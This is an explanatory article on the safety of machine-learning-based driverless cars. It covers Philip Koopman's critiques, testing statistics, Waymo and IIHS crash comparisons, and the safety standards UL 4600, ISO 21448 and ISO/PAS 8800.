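# Philip Koopman and driverless-car safety engineers on the reliability of machine learning

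## Koopman's work and why learned software is hard to test

Philip Koopman is an engineer and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars. His wider field is embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars, gas pipelines and power supplies. In "Just Turn Off All the Computers", a November 2025 episode of the podcast *Embedded*, Koopman said he began working on embedded systems in about 1980 and on self-driving cars in the mid-1990s. He has done more than 200 design reviews. He also served on submarines, where as a new crew member he spent about four hours at a time checking valves against a laminated list, because one wrong valve could kill everyone aboard.

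Much of Koopman's research was robustness testing, which means breaking robots on purpose. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, described a tool that inserted abnormal messages among the normal ones on a vehicle's internal network while a second program watched for breaches of a safety rule. It found mundane faults: clocks that ran backwards, arrays too small for the data, and stale readings that the software accepted as fresh. One robot began to windmill dangerously after it received infinity as a joint angle. A programmer can find the line of code responsible for a fault like that and fix it.

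In his 2022 keynote, *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering*, Koopman traced the path from safety work at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center to UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles that he originated, published in 2020. He wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) for regulators and for engineers at self-driving car companies. His *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) requires no mathematics beyond averages and extends the subject to embodied AI, which is AI based on machine learning that acts in the physical world, such as robotaxis (driverless taxis) and household robots. He also keeps a blog and a newsletter, where much of the argument below first appeared. In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, James (2026) reported that Koopman complained at a trade conference that June of a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety".

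### How carmakers showed that software was safe

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. They estimate the risk of each hazard by combining how likely it is with how bad the loss would be, then write requirements that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. They link each requirement to part of the design, the design to code, and the code to tests, so an assessor can trace a hazard to the code that guards against it. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right.

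The car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions, is ISO 26262. Functional safety takes more than correct code. In the Embedded interview, Koopman gave the example of a rental scooter whose payment system decides that the rider has not paid and jams on the brake. He was guessing at the mechanism, but scooters that stopped abruptly at speed did hurt people. The software may meet every written requirement because nobody wrote one that forbids hard braking at speed, and so nobody tested for it.

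Car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and leave society's moral ideas to settle what is unreasonable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, who teaches law at the University of Miami, explain that in practice a manufacturer works through its list of hazards until no single one carries an unreasonable risk, and then treats the car as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require the manufacturer to add up the risks across the list. Robotaxi companies usually talk about positive risk balance instead, which means causing no more harm overall than comparable human drivers.

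A car can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the newsletter article *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagined a city full of robotaxis that all drive like 18-year-olds. A regulator might find no specific defect that justified a recall, but the roads would still be more dangerous than before.

The traditional method also relied heavily on the driver, who judged whether conditions such as thick fog fell outside the automated system's operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds it was designed for) and steered around obstacles such as a mattress in the lane. ISO 26262 gives explicit credit for this, since the rigor it requires for each hazard depends partly on controllability, or how easily someone can avert the harm. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) asked what controllability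 rating to use when nobody is driving, and whether the scale, which stops at C3, needed a C4. Michael Wagner also co-wrote later papers with Koopman and worked with him at the Pittsburgh company Edge Case Research.

### What machine learning breaks

Developers train the software that a driverless car uses to recognise its surroundings, rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect examples, and a training program adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo worked out how this affects the traditional chain.

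ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that engineers can fully specify what each component should do. Salay and his co-authors asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" No complete one exists, and people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. The training data therefore take the place of the specification, but any set of examples is incomplete. Engineers can still state the top-level requirement ("identify pedestrians"), and partial rules can help, such as one that rejects any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall, but the detailed requirements that would normally come between them are missing.

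Learned software is also harder to review. A colleague can check an ordinary program line by line, but can check almost nothing by reading a table of weights. Retraining a network on slightly different data can also change its internal structure arbitrarily, so an earlier assessment may no longer apply. For that reason, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

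That leaves testing, in which developers hold back part of their data and score the trained system on it. The score is a statistical estimate that holds for inputs resembling the data. Dangerous situations are rarer than ordinary ones, so the data tend to contain few of them, and a system can do badly on all of them without much effect on its score. The usual standard for a good score is also too low for safety. In the Embedded interview, Koopman said that 99% is a great result in machine learning but leaves "six more nines to go" where lives depend on it.

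The software may also give no warning when it encounters something new. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may fail to recognise the worker as someone directing traffic, or as a person at all. In his 2026 newsletter essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalled that his team found the same kind of failure in an early perception system, where high-visibility clothing made workers harder to detect. The training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. A human driver will usually slow down when a scene looks odd, but learned software tends to be overconfident on such inputs.

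Engineers have proposed partial remedies. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki went on to examine every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and adapt it for learned components, but they still described understanding of the subject as in its infancy. In his 2018 slides, Koopman recommended pairing the learned "doer" with a "checker", a simple program that engineers can verify with conventional methods and that triggers a safe response when the doer leaves a permitted range. This works well for speed or steering but less well for perception, because a checker can reject a path through a pedestrian only if something has detected the pedestrian.

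For some years the car field gave the problem little attention. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) surveyed research from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers in general venues on safety, software and machine learning. Of these, 38 were about putting machine learning into safety-critical systems, 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it, and a larger group was about using it as a tool for safety analysis. They also searched two vehicle conferences separately. In those six years, one had published nothing on the safety of learned components and the other only a couple of papers. They did find interest rising in 2020, and their count of publications leaves out any work companies did in private.

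### The heavy tail

Koopman doubts that developers will ever reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure they record, although in principle enough mileage could make up for these difficulties. His reason, set out in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), is that the dangers of the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the risk.

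Two hypothetical cars each meet one hazard per million miles. The first faces 10 kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once per 10 million miles. Testing soon finds them, and each fix removes a tenth of the risk. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once per 100 billion miles, so each fix removes only 0.001% of the risk. If hazards arrive at random and every fix works, the share of risk left after M miles of testing is e^(−M/T), where T is the average distance between encounters with the same kind of hazard. Halving the risk therefore takes about 7 million miles of testing for the first car and about 69 billion for the second.

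Koopman's 2018 slides include a similar comparison over a billion miles of testing. With 100 kinds of surprise, the testers see each one about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, they see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman chose these numbers to make the point. How heavy the tail is in the real world is an empirical question, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about it.

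A billion miles is already out of reach for most test programs. American drivers average about one fatality per 100 million miles, according to Koopman's (2023) testimony to Congress, and a test has to run several times that far to provide much evidence about deaths. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) considered a generous plan: 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked by 10 million miles of road tests. Even then, the recordings would miss many of the kinds of events that each happen once per 100 million miles, about 37% of them if they occur at random. Koopman and Wagner concluded that a company will have to decide to deploy while still quite uncertain, and should commit beforehand to monitoring the fleet and acting on near misses.

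Simulation alone does not solve this problem. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a post on his blog, Koopman explained that a billion road miles would show how often the car fails and also expose it to a billion miles' worth of strange events. Simulated miles include such events only if somebody thought to add them. A simulator without kangaroos, for example, would never have revealed the fault he described in a test car taken to Australia, where its distance estimates went wrong because they relied on animals keeping their feet on the ground.

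### What changes as fleets grow

By the same arithmetic, a company will keep meeting new problems as it adds cars. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects a new batch with every tenfold increase. With 10 cars, success means driving down the road without hitting anything or being filmed going the wrong way. With 100, the cars must also handle things that don't happen every mile, such as blocked streets, wet concrete and passengers stepping out into traffic. With 1,000, they often meet situations that a few million miles of training data did not cover. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars when Koopman wrote. One of them had just failed to handle a road closure around a California grass fire, and a police officer had to get in and move it. A fleet of a million cars would routinely meet one-in-a-million situations.

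These thresholds are a rule of thumb from long experience. A reader of the newsletter objected that human drivers also do many strange and disruptive things that never appear in death counts. That is a fair point about the net harm from robotaxis, but it doesn't change the prediction about scale.

Rare events can also affect many cars at once. In 2019 Koopman's blog listed blizzards, wildfires and Halloween costumes as examples. Every car in a fleet also shares the same software defects. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the technology journalist Junko Yoshida recounts how a power outage in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo cars in December 2025. A few dozen stalled cars would have been a nuisance, but hundreds snarled traffic across the city.

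### Whether larger models shorten the tail

Developers reply that a good enough model does not have to train on every case. One developer told Tech Brew (2026) that general-purpose vision algorithms already "do a pretty good job" with odd sights, and that the harder cases, which involve human behavior, require reasoning. People get about six hours of driver's education and can then reason through situations nobody showed them.

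This reply addresses the weakest point in the heavy-tail argument. The figure of 0.001% per fix holds only if 100,000 kinds of hazard need 100,000 separate fixes. A model that has learned what people look like in any clothing handles thousands of kinds at once. Simulation adds to the effect, since engineers who learn of one hazard, such as a kangaroo, can generate many examples of it. Waymo had also driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025, and the industry claims fewer severe crashes than human drivers have.

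Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the idea that more training solves the problem. Koopman's essay on edge cases cites a March *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Stopped school buses are common, and the developers knew about the problem and had help collecting examples. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which may make unwanted behavior hard to train away, but he calls this speculation.

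He also doubts that better object recognition is enough, because many hard cases are new combinations of familiar things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign, or a construction worker may hold up a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop in both cases, but in the second it has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help with some of these combinations but bets that it will not be enough.

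Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom a car can contact when its software has low confidence, for instance about the color of a traffic light. Koopman sees this as the industry's tacit admission that training cannot eliminate the problem of rare situations. But the companies may just as well be acting prudently, since a careful operator would want a fallback however few of those situations remained. The arrangement works only if the software requests help in time, a problem Koopman considers far from solved.

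## Does the crash record show that driverless cars are safe enough?

A developer could try to avoid the argument about rare events by letting the cars drive and counting the deaths. If there are few deaths over enough miles, it might not matter that nobody can explain what the software has learned.

### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. If deaths occur at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving M miles without one is e^(−rM). When that chance is 5%, a fleet that drives M miles without a death has shown with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the distance needed is −ln(1−C)/r. American drivers' rate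 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

Each death during the test increases the miles required, to about 435 million after one death and 578 million after two. A good fleet can also fail through bad luck. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate has only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, though it has an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 578 million miles.

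Aerospace engineers knew this problem well. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that nobody could test flight software for long enough to show the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires.

Safety engineers discussed RAND's calculation on a mailing list in December 2025. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called it dated and listed reasons why a good mileage count might still not show acceptable safety, beginning with software updates. Peter Ladkin (2025) replied under the same title that he saw nothing dated in the questions, the calculations or the answers. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Koopman's list concerns how far a count of past miles applies to the cars now on the road, which is a different problem. The expectation that no company would drive such distances any time soon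 is, however, out of date. In October 2023, when each company had driven about 5 million miles in San Francisco, Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, told the city's transportation authority that proof would take more than 100 million miles, and Waymo has since driven well over twice that.

### Waymo's record

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 271.3 million rider-only miles, its term for miles driven with no human driver in the car. The results cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

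| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car. The human figures come from police reports of crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo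 makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage there.

A company's analysis of its own product needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each robotaxi incident from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. If no two of the three agreed on a case, they settled it by discussion. They judged only 22% of 736 crashes to be reportable or possibly so.

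Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The Institute compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall figure varied by city: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

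Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is subjective, and Waymo supplied the mileage. But the Institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's 82%, although the two used different methods. Their results differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses counted different kinds of crash, and the Institute averaged human driving over the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its baseline toward the busier streets its cars use. The Institute's method probably makes Waymo look worse than it should in San Francisco.

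The types of crashes are also consistent with careful driving. The Institute found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

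If these figures are right, delaying driverless cars allows harm that they would have prevented. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people die when a double standard slows the adoption of something safer. Slotkin also cites a later RAND study that compared deploying cars only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. In its model, deploying early prevented more harm. The model assumes that the cars are already somewhat safer than people, which the evidence supports for injuries but has not yet established for deaths.

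### What the arithmetic allows on deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of them. It does report 94.8%, or 55, fewer serious or fatal crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for Waymo, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. At least one crash involving a Waymo was fatal. In January 2025, a Tesla traveling at 98 miles per hour struck vehicles stopped in San Francisco traffic, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The number of fatal crashes is therefore probably between one and three, excluding crashes on freeways and any for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report.

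RAND's formula then gives these results, if each fatal crash caused one death:

| Deaths | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 271 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | just under 95% |
| 1 | 435 million | 79% |
| 2 | 578 million | 57% |
| 3 | 711 million | 34% |

The fatality record alone cannot yet show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The comparison with the national rate is rough because that rate covers all roads and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

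The count of robotaxi deaths has to include a death that a speeding Tesla caused, because the human death rate also includes people who died in crashes that a careful driver could not have avoided. Koopman points out in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are different claims.

Serious injuries offer better evidence. Waymo's cars had three serious or fatal crashes. Even if the true figure were about nine, the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, they would have had 85% fewer than human drivers. They could kill as many people per mile only if their crashes were far more lethal than usual. That seems unlikely for cars that keep to the speed limit, though a rare software fault could cause a kind of crash that people seldom have.

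Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover fatal crashes that happened between human drivers, but not new kinds that the software might cause. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Joseph Sifakis dismissed an American company's claim of 10 billion or more accident-free simulated miles, because nobody has a criterion for showing that such tests cover all the dangerous situations.

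### Koopman's objections to the comparison

In a reply to a reader, Koopman called Waymo's claims overstated and said that, even if true, they do not apply to other companies. He is clearly right on the second point. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because neither disclosed its mileage. Whether Waymo's claims are overstated depends on several objections, some of which the studies address better than others.

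Koopman considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety features with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, with those drivers and cars on them. It also points to a 25-million-mile study, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that used a second baseline of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars.

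Professional drivers are a tougher comparison. A research program at Hunter College in New York claimed in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. According to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, the researchers retracted the report after Waymo pointed out significant flaws. In their revised version, Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer serious or fatal ones. Waymo's published miles come from other cities, so this is weak evidence either way.

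Neither Waymo nor the Institute has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. They also could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. But a group of human drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match Waymo's injury rate. Koopman has also objected to baselines from the pandemic years, when driving was unusual. Teoh and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left out 2021.

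Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, on the way to a passenger or a charging depot. This lowers their rate of injury crashes, because an empty car contains nobody to injure, while a human-driven car always contains at least one person. But it cannot explain most of the difference. If half of Waymo's miles were empty and had no injury crashes, the rate on the other half would be twice the overall rate, or 1.34 per million miles, which is still 64% below the human figure. Airbags in a Waymo fire whether or not anyone is inside, and an empty car is as dangerous to a pedestrian as an occupied one, yet airbag deployments and pedestrian injuries also show large reductions.

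The cars can ask remote assistants for help, so the crash record reflects the performance of the software and the assistants together. That combined record is the right measure for someone deciding whether to allow the service, but it is weaker evidence of how reliable the learned software is. The assistants also may not keep up with demand. Slotkin recounts that during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, the cars handled more than 7,000 dark intersections and nobody was hurt, but they sent requests faster than the remote team could clear them.

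Koopman also warns that a safety record from one set of streets may not hold on another. So far Waymo's has held, with an injury-crash rate at least 65% below the human benchmark in each of the five areas. These include Atlanta, which the analysis of data through December 2025 had left out because Waymo had driven too little there. But none of these places gets much snow, and both studies exclude freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

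The hardest objection to answer is Koopman's argument that every software update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling shows whether a technology has worked overall, but a city needs to know whether next week's version will work too.

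Updates do not seem to have made Waymo's cars worse. Its published total of injury crashes rose from about 122 at the end of 2025 to about 183 in June 2026, while its total mileage grew by 100.6 million miles. That is about 0.6 injury crashes per million added miles, slightly below its earlier average of 0.71. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would expect about three injury crashes a week, and an update that tripled that number would probably be obvious within a few weeks. Deaths are too rare to reveal a bad update this quickly. An update that made the cars three times as deadly as human drivers would cause about one death every eight weeks, and by then Waymo might have released several more updates.

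Before each release, Waymo claims that its cars are safe enough based on its own safety framework and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). It uses crash data afterwards as a check, and does not claim that crash statistics show the cars to be safe enough. Waymo and Koopman agree on this point.

### Whether a lower average is enough

Even a perfect count of deaths would not show how the harm is distributed. Koopman imagines that every car in America becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He argues that few people would accept it, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year, so they must care about something besides the total.

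He calls a pattern like this a risk hot spot, meaning a group of incidents with a common feature, such as the same kind of victim or the same mistake. In a milder version, robotaxi passengers would never die but pedestrian deaths would triple. There were 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, while people who cannot afford a robotaxi would face much greater danger on foot.

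Waymo's data show no sign of that shift, since injuries to pedestrians have fallen by more than injuries overall. The hot spots have mostly been patterns of behavior. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater, and into a scene where police had their weapons drawn, and they have blocked fire trucks. Most of these incidents injured nobody, and crash statistics would not include some of the harm they could cause. For example, a robotaxi that delays a fire engine could harm people in a burning building without being in a crash. And if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison because nothing touched its vehicle.

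The worst known case involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed underneath a Cruise car. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes how the car then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the person pinned below it. Cruise paid a settlement of about $10 million, California regulators fined it for being less than truthful about the event, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. In a table of crashes per mile, this would count as one injury crash that a human driver started.

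In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to companies calling such crashes unavoidable, because a careful driver would already have slowed down where children might run out. One of Waymo's own benchmarks is an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict, but Koopman notes that it covers only how the driver responds once the conflict is visible.

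Slotkin replies that this reasoning holds machines to a standard nobody applies to people. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare a robotaxi with an idealized version of themselves. A few stalled Waymos made the news in December 2025, while the day's deaths in ordinary crashes did not. News coverage is a poor guide to risk, and the death of a child hit by a drunk driver matters no less because such deaths are common.

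Koopman answers that people apply this standard to each other all the time. Society punishes drunk driving as a specific behavior instead of waiting to see how it affects the average, and robotaxi companies advertise that computers don't drink. A person who kept driving past stopped school buses could lose their license even if they had never hit anyone. He asks for cars that are acceptable on several counts at once, not for perfection.

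The two positions conflict less over what to do than they seem to. A hot spot usually has a common cause that engineers can look for, and regulators can require a fix while the cars keep running. The argument from delay applies when regulators take the fleet off the road. Waymo estimates that it prevents one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, a two-month shutdown would have led to seven or eight more serious crashes. Regulators would have to weigh those crashes against the harm the defect might do in the same two months, which is much harder to estimate.

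## Safety cases and three standards for driverless cars

Koopman and Waymo agree that a company should base each release on a safety case. The method is older than driverless cars. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Koopman and Widen trace UL 4600's definition of "safety case" to a British Ministry of Defence standard.

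### One claim from start to finish

The top claim in a safety case is that the whole car is acceptably safe. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. One smaller claim might be that the car detects road workers well enough. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The company first has to define "well enough". It settles on no more than one late detection per 10,000 workers, where "late" means the car is already too close to stop. It argues that its test recordings resemble the work zones where the car will drive, and that the car did well on them, with no late detections in 30,000 recorded encounters. By the formula RAND applied to deaths, this shows with 95% confidence that the true rate of late detections is below one in 10,000.

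A reviewer then looks for defeaters, the safety engineers' term for facts that would undermine the argument. Only 300 of the recorded workers wore yellow rain gear. The car detected none of them late, but 300 encounters are only enough to show that the rate of late detections for such workers is below 1%, and 1% is 100 times the limit. The company could collect thousands more recordings in the rain or keep its cars out of work zones in wet weather. Instead, it decides that rain gear is too rare to matter, writes that assumption into the safety case and releases the car.

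The company also attaches a safety performance indicator to the claim, which is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether the claim still holds. Here the measurement is late detections per 10,000 workers, and the threshold is one. A car cannot count the workers it failed to detect, so a slower, more capable program reviews the recordings afterwards, and people check a sample of its results.

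A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass ten workers a day will pass 300,000 workers in a month, so the claim allows about 30 late detections. In the first rainy month, the company counts 80. No worker was in a car's path and no one was hurt, but the claim is false, because chance alone would almost never produce 80 late detections when about 30 are expected. Of the 80, 72 involved the 20,000 workers in yellow rain gear, a rate of 0.36%. A car with that error rate has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 300 test encounters without a mistake, so the original test could easily have missed the problem.

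The company now keeps its cars out of wet work zones while it collects more recordings, retrains the software and tests it separately on yellow clothing. It also has to correct its safety argument, because somebody assumed that an uncommon kind of clothing was too rare to matter, and other claims, such as those about cyclists in rain capes, may depend on the same assumption. If the company had only counted crashes, it would not have found these problems until a car hit someone.

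### UL 4600

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must cover. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published it in April 2020. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020), Koopman said, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." The project grew out of a talk Wagner gave in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A panel of 31 experts, with members from Uber, Nissan, an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation, approved the text.

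Most of the 281 pages in the standard's first edition are requirements, each followed by a list of prompts. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving car to black tire treads on fresh black asphalt. A company can skip the ones that don't apply to its vehicle. Like the laminated valve list on Koopman's submarine, the lists protect against forgetting something. A design team is supposed to add its own items.

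The standard leaves many decisions to the company. When it published the standard, Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said that the document sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk and does not cover road testing. The company needs an independent assessor, who can be one of its own employees, though Koopman recommends an outside firm. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team judge its technical substance. The company can keep the whole case private. There is no certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only "the people in the room" know when an assessor has signed off.

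UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third and current edition in March 2023. Its main addition is a set of examples for trucks. Koopman had expected a new edition every year or two, but the standard is now changing more slowly. The scope statement, in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

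### ISO 21448 and the dangers nobody has found

UL 4600 is an umbrella standard, and companies usually meet parts of it by following narrower ones. One of these is ISO 21448 (2022), which covers SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with cars that are dangerous even when they work exactly as built. The specification may have a gap, for example if nobody wrote that yellow emergency tape means "keep out", or the technology may fall short, as when a radar pulse produces no return. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a shortfall into hazardous behavior, like the rain gear in the example above.

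The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | A worker in an orange vest on a clear day | Fog that hides a worker from the cameras |
| **Unknown** | A purple vest that nobody has tested but the car detects | Yellow rain gear, before anyone has noticed the problem |

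Engineers use analysis, simulation and road tests to find unknown hazardous scenarios. When they find one, they either improve the car until it handles the scenario safely or change the operational design domain so that the car avoids it. They repeat this until they judge that the remaining hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, no longer add up to an unreasonable risk.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes a developer can reach an acceptable level of risk before release, which a heavy tail of dangers may make impossible. They acknowledge that the standard provides for fixing hazards that emerge later, but the risk is still supposed to be acceptable on the first day. UL 4600 allows for a company that expects its car to be safe enough but is quite uncertain, so it requires safety performance indicators and a process for acting on them.

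Whether the presumption is reasonable depends on how heavy the tail is, which developers can partly measure. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, gives the chance that the next hazard will be of a kind they have never seen. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of hazards met. After a billion miles, each of Koopman's two hypothetical cars would have met about 1,000 hazards. The car that faces 10 kinds of hazard would have met each kind about 100 times, so its estimate is close to zero. The car that faces 100,000 kinds would have met about 990 exactly once, so its estimate is 99%. A company that reported this figure would answer much of Koopman's objection, at least for the hazards it notices.

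### ISO/PAS 8800

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains in detail how to build a safe component from training data. ISO published a 172-page document on that in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full international standard. Simon Burton, a safety researcher at the University of York, led the working group for it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in any mass-produced road vehicle except mopeds, so it covers ordinary cars as well as driverless ones. Unlike ISO 21448, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Engineers first use the other standards to work out what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, then use ISO/PAS 8800 to set safety requirements for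 the learned parts.

This fills part of the gap that Salay and colleagues found between "identify pedestrians" and the training data. Developers refine the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the AI component, with metrics and thresholds, and then into requirements on the data. They treat a dataset much as they would treat software under ISO 26262, analysing how its flaws could cause harm, then specifying, designing, checking and maintaining it. For the road workers, a data requirement might set a minimum number of recordings for each color of clothing in each kind of weather, which would have exposed the shortage of yellow rain gear before release.

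The document also requires an assurance argument for the AI system, which becomes one branch of the car's safety case. It discusses what kinds of evidence can support the argument and how to combine numerical targets with non-numerical reasoning. Developers have to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in service, and retrained software has to be validated and approved again. ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk, so each project has to make its own argument, as under UL 4600.

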